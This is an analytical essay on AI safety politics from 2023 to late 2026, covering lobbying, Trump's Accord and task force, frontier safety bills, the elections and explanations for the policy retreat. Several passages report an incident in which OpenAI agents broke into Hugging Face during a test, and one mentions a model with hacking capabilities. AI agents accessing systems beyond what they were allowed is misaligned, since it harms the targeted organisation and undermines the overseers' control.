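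The evidence of influence is stronger when a particular decision can be traced to a particular person or company. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 meet that test, and Mistral's access to President Macron comes close. Some of Trump's appointments also come close. His AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI. They could influence policy from inside the White House without having to lobby it, but Trump may have chosen them because they shared his views.

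In Congress, the industry's biggest request was a federal law overriding the states' rules, which it still hadn't won by early December 2026. Stopping a bill is much easier than passing one, and Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the elections that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A committee with more than $20 million left over may also deter some members from proposing a safety bill at all, which wouldn't show up in lobbying filings or voting records.

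## Was the loss of momentum lasting?

Attention to catastrophic risk from AI had returned by the autumn of 2026, and in Congress it was probably stronger than in 2023. Public institutions had partly recovered, but binding federal rules had not recovered at all. In early December, no federal law or order required frontier developers to report their safety tests; only state laws did.

### What brought the issue back

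The change began in spring 2026 with the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier danger that officials could test for. The order on "covered frontier models", with its classified cyber benchmarks, and the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable followed in June. Both fitted the security framing that the Trump administration already accepted.

Some members of Congress were also working on AI safety before the summer. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Saxena. The draft already included safety rules for the largest models, so later incidents can't have prompted them.

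In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This gave legislators a real event to point to, whereas the warnings of 2023 had mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to Obernolte and Trahan's safety bill and asked for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The two senators who had proposed licensing frontier models three years earlier also responded. Josh Hawley's subcommittee began investigating the attack, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman for information.

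People inside the companies then raised the alarm. Employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Their support for a slowdown went further than the sentence about extinction that the leaders of the main labs had signed in 2023, which asked for no particular policy.

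Congress reacted within days. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described dozens of lawmakers from both parties promoting proposals. Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Cruz said on a daytime talk show, "This is scary stuff." By contrast, catastrophic risk had hardly come up at Altman's hearing in 2023.

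Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the same article, thought that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That may be true, but Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The break-in seems to explain the stronger reaction better. Rob Wiblin credits both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers in areas such as AI safety, and he advocates tougher rules, but the timing supports his explanation.

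Sceptics saw a political campaign. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The question was reasonable, since the nonprofits do have some ties to people at Anthropic. But coordination would have no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and Musk is an unlikely participant in a plan to help Democrats.

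### Trump's reply and the White House Accord

Trump dismissed the warnings on 14 September, calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, had made nearly the opposite argument in Paris, warning that big companies ask for safety rules because the rules help them against competitors. Different rules might enrich or ruin the large labs, but the same rule can't do both. The executives also wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would have hurt each of them less than slowing down alone.

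Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. No law enforces the accord, though according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised to set up internal controls that track what their AI systems can do, create teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

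Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They settled on two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review whether they are complying.

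The deadlines and the board committee go beyond the July 2023 commitments, though Biden's list of dangers was much longer. One aim of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. In 2025 the administration had left loss of control out of the duties it gave its testing centre, so the new wording is a real change in what the White House is willing to discuss.

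The purpose of the promises has also changed. Biden's officials presented the 2023 commitments as a first step towards law. Trump opposes binding safety rules, so for him the Accord is closer to a replacement for law.

In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Fortune (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), Trump wanted it to consult consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). According to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026), Clayton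 may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

The Force is a new public institution with a safety role, and its head reports to the president. But Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, and because he created it on his own, he or a later president could abolish it without anyone else's approval. The government's expert testing body still had a small budget, an acting director and limits on what it could publish. The institutional recovery in the United States was therefore only partial. Britain's institute, with more money and direct access to the prime minister, had done much better.

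### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims before he left for Shenzhen in November. The two sides would try to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice on testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other directly to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Sharing good practice on testing is closest to frontier safety policy. An alert system could also help, since an AI agent's break-in to a foreign network might otherwise be mistaken for a government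 attack.

On 20 November, after the meeting, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put this in a written statement. The understanding concerns which decisions armed forces may leave to AI, and it would place no obligations on companies training frontier models.

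Trump ruled out anything stronger on the same trip. He told Asian and Pacific leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi used the occasion to call for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their governments are discussing AI risk more directly than they did in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but so far the talks have not limited what developers may do.

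### What the federal bills would do

Members of Congress wrote far more specific frontier safety bills in 2026 than in 2023.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Risk plans, outside audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Trahan was rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in July; Lieu planned to keep pushing it |
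| Senate safety bill | Cruz and John Thune (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Developers test models with government experts | Talks stalled in September; Cruz was looking to 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a federal agency exists | Introduced in September |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would put more duties on larger developers. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, whereas Altman had wanted the government to license the developers themselves in 2023.

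The strongest part of the bill is its emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Biden's reporting section gave the government no such power. Because the new power covers internal use, officials could act before a model is released, though they would have to decide whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face was evidence of such a risk.

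Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the start of December, Trahan was preparing a version that Obernolte had not accepted. Her version would keep stricter state laws in force and require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement (Lau and colleagues). The original bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties. If Trahan proceeds without Obernolte, she may lose the Republican votes that made the bill promising.

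Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown if an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Trump had earlier said he favoured kill switches, so the bill has a better chance than most of avoiding his veto.

Lieu and Obernolte led the 2024 House task force, whose report had no chapter on catastrophic risk and recommended moving in small steps. Less than two years later, each sponsored a bill that would let a cabinet secretary stop an AI system. This is some of the clearest evidence that individual legislators changed their minds.

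Senate talks on an AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled in September 2026. Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced an AI bill together in November 2023, and Thune had since become majority leader. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a new version as early as the following week. It would address nuclear and biological threats that AI makes worse, and unnamed sources told Politico that drafts made companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled and Cruz said he was frustrated, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

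Timing was part of the problem, because the House had only one week left before a recess that lasted until after the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. That day, the House voted 417 to 3 to pass a bill on AI's electricity use, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats later blocked the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), but it had come much closer to becoming law than any of the frontier safety bills.

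### What the elections changed

In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and took six governorships from Republicans. Victories on that scale had many causes, and AI was probably not the main one. Wiblin, who has a strong incentive to emphasize AI's importance, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth biggest cause.

AI influenced votes mostly through the issue of data centres. Exit pollsters asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so the ballot measures are easier to interpret than the polls. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures that Talking Points Memo classed as limiting data centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. That count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas measure that banned a type of battery storage.

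An August poll of Americans, by the same survey team as the Talking Points Memo article, suggests that the issue of data centres helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres anyway, but the link held after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. Some voters may instead have turned against data centres because they disliked Trump, who had said that people without them could live in "squalor". Few opponents had mentioned distrust of AI itself.

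The lame-duck Congress gave an early sign that the election result had settled little. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for a bill, already passed by the Senate, to speed up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres. Forty-six House Democrats supported it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). These Democrats could tell voters that they were lowering bills, because the bill also covers renewable energy and, as introduced, directed federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres. But Congress would probably not have started with this bill if it had taken the election as a demand to slow AI down.

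The elections brought in some people who care about frontier risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards that independent experts verify, with fines for violations. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. In November, House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen people. It plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction, but like Schumer's working group in 2023, it can't approve a bill.

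### What Congress can do in 2027

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans, and they could find them. Cruz says he hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, and Hawley and John Kennedy have both pushed for action.

The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would also have to vote against a president of their own party. Wiblin thinks that only another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face attack would produce those votes or change Trump's mind. National Law Review also doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law without a major incident.

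Congress can get round the veto by attaching AI provisions to bills that a president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund the federal testing centre properly. But rivalry with China is still the easiest basis for agreement on AI. The AI measure with the best prospects in this year's defence bill was a set of tighter limits on chip sales to China, which Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported.

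The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Sanders wants a ban. Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, though her 2024 bill had only voluntary standards. Others favour licences, liability, taxes or federal charters like those banks have. The senators who wanted regulation in 2023 were divided in much the same way.

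Lawmakers also haven't settled who would write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, complaining of a "perception that we haven't done anything". Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea. Ron Wyden, the next chair of the Finance Committee, was noncommittal, and Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdiction. They have a point, since Schumer's working group handed its work back to the committees. But AI involves so many subjects that the original Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

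Congress is likely to start with hearings, which need neither 60 votes nor Trump's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request for now, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. These could recover some of the information the government stopped receiving when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, though the Democrats would first have to know what to ask for.

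## Which explanation of the retreat fits the evidence best?

A combination of two causes fits the evidence better than any single one. Leaders lost interest, as they usually do with political issues, before they had passed much law, and then Trump returned to office and reversed US policy outright. Rivalry with China, lobbying and the lack of visible harm made the retreat easier to defend, but none of them works well as the main explanation.

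Most people who have written about the retreat name several causes. Kraus puts Trump's influence first, and also lists geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Whittlestone mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition. Nearly everything on these lists did happen, so they are hard to get wrong. It is more useful to ask what else should be true if one of these causes explains most of the retreat.

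### What each explanation predicts

France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, and the US Senate's leaders put innovation first in May 2024. Any explanation that starts with Trump's return has to account for both, since they happened before it. It also has to account for why attention to AI safety recovered in 2026, under the same president, with the same rival and largely the same industry.

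The Seoul summit of May 2024 is weaker evidence of an early retreat, because ministers there gave detailed warnings alongside the new talk of innovation. Kraus calls the summit "safety-minded".

| Explanation | When the retreat should start | Where it should be strongest | What should happen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of US administration | January 2025. Wrong: France and the Senate moved earlier | The US, then its allies. Partly right | No return under Trump. Right about binding federal rules, wrong about attention |
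| Rivalry with China | As China catches up. Partly right: the argument grew after DeepSeek | The US. Partly right: Australia and Canada also retreated | No return while the rivalry lasts. Wrong about attention |
| Industry pressure | After companies lobby. Right in France, doubtful for Trump's 2023 promise | Where AI companies matter most. Partly right: California later passed SB 53 | No return while companies resist. Hard to judge: some changed sides |
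| European stagnation | Before 2023, when growth was already weak. Wrong | Europe. Wrong: the US went further | No return without better growth. Wrong in Britain |
| Fading attention | A year or two after the peak. Right | Most countries. Mostly right: China is an exception | A return after a shock. Right |
| Advocates' mistakes | After the mistakes. Partly right | Where advocates were most active. Mixed: Britain kept its institute | No return until advocates change their methods. Probably wrong |
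| Reasonable updating | Once predictions have had time to fail. Wrong in France | Everywhere, since the evidence is the same. Wrong | A return when harm appears. Right |

The change of administration doesn't fit the timing of the retreat, yet no other explanation accounts for the date the federal reporting duty ended. Trump also did not continue Biden's leadership in AI diplomacy. Biden's officials had introduced a UN resolution on AI that 193 countries supported, and had brought American and Chinese officials together for talks in Geneva. According to Kraus, several of these efforts fizzled or lost priority in 2025.

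But others were changing course independently of Trump. NATO published a revised AI strategy in 2024 with a section on misuse, and in the same month it began planning to adopt new technologies faster. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed a major state AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

Rivalry with China is also a weak explanation, because it already existed when AI safety was popular. Kraus notes that American searches for "AI race" rose after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just before the summits and statements of 2023. Biden restricted chip exports to China and then regulated American developers. Competition therefore didn't force anyone to give up safety rules, though people who already wanted to could use it as a good argument.

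It is often unclear whether industry was influencing politics or following it. Air Street Press points out that most technology companies stressed their political neutrality in 2022 and 2023. As Trump's return became more likely, they rushed to present themselves as champions of American values, and OpenAI and Anthropic partnered with defence companies. Companies that were following the political mood can't also have been its main cause.

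Economic weakness in Europe explains why the competitiveness argument was so well received there. The United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to figures Kraus cites, so European governments had reason to fear being left with nothing to regulate. But Europe's economy was already weak when its leaders signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU kept its binding duties on frontier developers while the faster-growing United States dropped its own.

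### Fading attention and policy windows

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". He thought public interest in many problems went through five stages:

- Experts worry about a problem that most people haven't noticed.
- An event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem.
- People realise what a solution would cost, and who would have to pay.
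- Interest falls, because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and others are simply bored.
- The problem gets only occasional attention, although institutions founded at the peak tend to carry on.

Downs's issue-attention cycle fits the retreat surprisingly well. ChatGPT and the pause letter belong to its second stage, when the public discovers a problem and is eager to solve it. By late 2023 it was clear which companies stood to bear the costs of regulation, such as Mistral in France, and a year later California's AI companies were fighting SB 1047. Downs expected institutions created during the period of enthusiasm to outlast it, as the safety institutes did. He also expected a once-prominent issue to recapture attention now and then, as AI risk did in 2026.

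Downs's theory has limits as an explanation of the retreat. He was writing about the public, and Americans' general concern about AI did not fall after 2023. Few of them had ever ranked it among their main concerns, so it was mostly politicians and journalists who lost interest. Downs also didn't say how long each stage should last, so his theory fits almost any issue that rises and then falls. It can't explain why the United States revoked its rule while the European Union kept one.

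The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when officials recognise a problem, a proposal is ready to use, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly.

In 2023 Congress recognised the problem and political interest was high, but the senators who wanted rules disagreed about what to regulate. In 2026 the proposals were much better developed, and Obernolte and Trahan had written theirs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But political conditions were now unfavourable, because Trump opposed binding rules and could veto them. Kingdon's theory, unlike Downs's, therefore explains why Congress talked so much about AI in both years but passed no frontier safety law in either.

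Whittlestone gave similar advice for periods when governments have lost interest. She thought that a stunning new capability or a high-profile failure might revive their concern, and that people should have blueprints for regulation ready. She named these possible triggers in advance, which is harder than identifying a policy window after it has opened.

### What did the OpenAI board crisis change?

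On 17 November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. The board controlled the company and had a duty to make sure that AI benefited humanity. Three of its six members had deep ties to effective altruism, according to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many had come to see an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems.

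Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft if the directors didn't resign. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Many people saw the episode as a contest between caution and speed. Portside's *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, a column published days later, declared that one side had "clearly won out". The episode was also effective altruism's second embarrassment in a year, after the fall of the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of the movement's best-known figures. Roberts (2023) made the comparison in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* while Altman was still out of his job. Critics could now easily attack effective altruists for wanting to advise governments on the future of humanity when they couldn't manage a board.

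It isn't even clear that the board fired Altman over safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later former directors were still saying that safety concerns had made the firing necessary, and the new board rejected this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). A committee of the new board had commissioned the review, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI released only a summary. The two accounts may also overlap, since a director who thinks a chief executive is misleading the board about safety would be concerned about both trust and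 safety.

The crisis clearly hurt the standing of safety advocates in Silicon Valley, but it is much harder to find a government that changed course because of it. Macron publicly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models on the day of the firing, so he can't have been reacting to it. Six months later, ministers in Seoul were still warning about loss of control, and California's Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously. The Bankman-Fried scandal is another reason for doubt, because governments took up the movement's main concern within months of the scandal breaking in November 2022.

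The November 2023 board crisis probably had a more lasting effect on OpenAI itself. Afterwards the company no longer had a board likely to overrule Altman, and over the next eighteen months it moved from calling for licences to opposing them. The crisis may have contributed to that shift, but so may the change in national politics.

The crisis could also have strengthened the case for regulation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to organisations linked to effective altruism, told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary schemes of this kind "working as intended". If a board with the formal power to fire the chief executive couldn't make the dismissal last, a company's promises to the White House were less reliable than they had seemed. There is little sign that Congress drew this conclusion.

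### Did safety advocates use the wrong methods?

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who takes the risks seriously, has made the most detailed case that advocates contributed to their own defeat. Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that advocates tried to pass more than the policy window after ChatGPT allowed. They had pushed for binding rules on dangers that mostly didn't exist yet. Such rules impose paperwork and reporting immediately, while nobody can point to a benefit.

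Leicht also thought the warnings had damaged advocates' credibility. Advocates usually hedged them carefully, but officials remember the frightening scenario and forget the hedge. By his account, some decision-makers came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent danger than the evidence justified, and trusted advocates less when the evidence turned out to be weaker. This is plausible, but he names no official who reacted this way.

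In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published two months later, just after the Paris summit, Leicht explained why the old methods had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so experts could brief them on the technology and include a warning about its risks. His main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, whether or not they did, and could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

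Advocates then had to compete like any other lobby, and according to Leicht they had very little political leverage. Voters agreed with them but didn't vote on the issue. Safety was associated with Democrats closely enough to provoke Republicans, but Democrats didn't care enough to defend it. Congress couldn't pass safety measures quietly as a technical matter because they were politically too difficult.

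Much of this has held up. Leicht preferred to build and protect institutions before seeking binding rules, and the British institute has done well. But some of his advice looks worse now. He warned advocates against using up their credibility on state laws or on alliances with opponents of data centres. State laws became the only binding frontier rules in the United States, and opposition to data centres became the main way AI affected votes. He also saw "notably little hope" that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but House Democrats pressed that year for a vote on AI safeguards before the elections.

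In his defence, he had accepted that an accident could change the politics, and had said only that no one should count on one. His doubts about state laws also have some merit, since OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under California's law.

Campaigners who want a mass movement agree with Leicht that the old approach failed, but they think it failed because it left the public out. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, describe most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Cathy Rogers, one of the researchers, thinks experts underestimate how well ordinary people can follow a complex subject. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, thinks the climate movement shows that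 activists shouldn't let an industry set the terms of debate.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, replies that a movement needs a simple demand, and that the right demand in AI keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around stopping at GPT-4 would have been useless two years later. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk. He also thinks that politicians listen to public anger only while it looks spontaneous. He credits such anger with helping to defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and fears that money from safety donors would have made the anger easy to dismiss.

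That is a serious objection to donors paying to create a movement, but a weaker one to public involvement in general, since by his own account the public helped win one of the few victories of 2025.

The other critics don't agree on what the mistakes were. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with people in the field, found no consensus, although relying too much on theoretical argument was one of the most common complaints. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the extinction message itself. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a counterexample, since it changed minds about nuclear war, but they respond that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a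 community that long avoided everyday worries such as jobs because it feared they would push catastrophic risk out of legislation.

Advocates can't have been both too eager for binding rules and too timid, at least not in the same place. Attention also returned in 2026 without any clear change in their methods, which is stronger evidence that their strategy wasn't the main cause of the retreat. The immediate causes of the renewed attention were Anthropic's new model, the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from inside the companies. Advocates' mistakes may still have made the retreat worse, and better preparation may have helped legislators respond when the issue came back.

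### Had governments learned that the risk was smaller?

The explanation that reflects best on governments is that they looked at the evidence and became less worried. Air Street Press made this case shortly before Trump's second inauguration. It argued that deepfakes had not destroyed public debate during elections, and that the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons was still "more hypothetical than real". It also argued that AI agents were too brittle for sophisticated crimes, and that many of the alarming attacks in research papers worked only under conditions that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Even Dario Amodei, who had warned Congress about biological weapons in 2023, published a 15,000-word essay in 2024 about how much good AI could do.

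Meanwhile, people were finding AI useful. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about the benefits of AI products rose by 10 points in France and Germany and by 4 points in the United States between 2022 and 2024.

Many people also came to believe that progress was slowing, but the reports of a slowdown came too late to have started the retreat. The first appeared in November 2024, after the Senate roadmap, the veto of SB 1047 and the US election. Several news organisations reported that month that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from training ever larger models. GPT-5 then disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and Sriram Krishnan's claim that the idea of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong" fits that mood. Slower progress should also have made a few months' lead over China less valuable, at least to anyone who thought the race was about AGI, yet American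 officials were saying at the time that the race was more urgent than ever.

The larger problem with this explanation is that the politicians who retreated rarely gave it as their reason. France wanted to protect its companies, and Trump objected to censorship and red tape. Newsom did ask for rules based on evidence, and is probably the best example of a politician waiting for more of it. The harmlessness of GPT-4 was also weaker evidence against the warnings of 2023 than it looked, because they mostly concerned more powerful models.

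Governments were also slow to respond when the evidence became more worrying. By August 2025 Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because of concerns about biological threats. Trump's action plan called for screening of synthetic DNA, but his administration did not restore the requirement to report test results, which would have been an easy way to find out whether the danger was growing.

Reasonable updating explains officials' behavior in 2026 well, since they paid attention once the danger was visible. This suggests that many politicians had wanted to see something happen first and were never hostile to the idea of catastrophic risk.

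### Was there much of a consensus to lose?

The retreat needs less explanation if the agreement of 2023 was shallow. Most of what leaders and companies endorsed that year was voluntary, and few senators had backed binding rules. Leicht's account also suggests shallow agreement, since it describes politicians who knew little about AI accepting the first good briefing they got. Accepting a briefing did not mean they were willing to lose political support for the sake of safety.

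Trippenbach and colleagues add that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to issues that voters rank low, so leaders could drop frontier safety with as little political risk as they had faced in taking it up.

This view explains the speed of the retreat better than any of the others, but it can be overstated. Britain, Canada and Australia all planned binding rules at some point. Those plans might have failed anyway, but abandoning them was still a loss, even if there were no laws to repeal. Air Street Press is also right that 2023 left behind new institutions and a good deal of research, which would be surprising if nobody had been serious about AI safety.

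### What began the retreat, and what deepened it?

The retreat began with weak commitments that soon became hard to keep. In France, keeping them meant burdening a promising national company. In the Senate, members found it much easier to agree on funding innovation than on which kind of regulation to adopt. Neither problem depended on Trump, DeepSeek or a super PAC.

Trump's election did the most to deepen the retreat. He ended the federal reporting duty, ended the US government's role as the main promoter of AI safety abroad, and made "safety" a suspect word among Republicans. DeepSeek gave his officials a better argument for what they had already done. Lobbying probably mattered most in stopping or softening particular bills. Because there was no disaster, nobody faced consequences for any of this.

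It is impossible to say how far the retreat would have gone without Trump, because his election, press reports that AI progress was slowing, and DeepSeek's release of R1 all came within about three months. Britain delayed its bill while pursuing growth and courting Washington, and even ministers may not know which mattered more. A Harris administration would probably have kept Biden's order, but it would have faced the same Chinese models and divided Senate.

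The comparison with 2026 is also imperfect. Trump was still president and China was still the rival, but the models were far more capable, and several industry leaders who had resisted rules or kept quiet were now asking to slow down. The return of attention shows that Trump, China and the industry's money weren't enough to keep the subject off the political agenda after a serious incident, but not whether they would have been enough without one.
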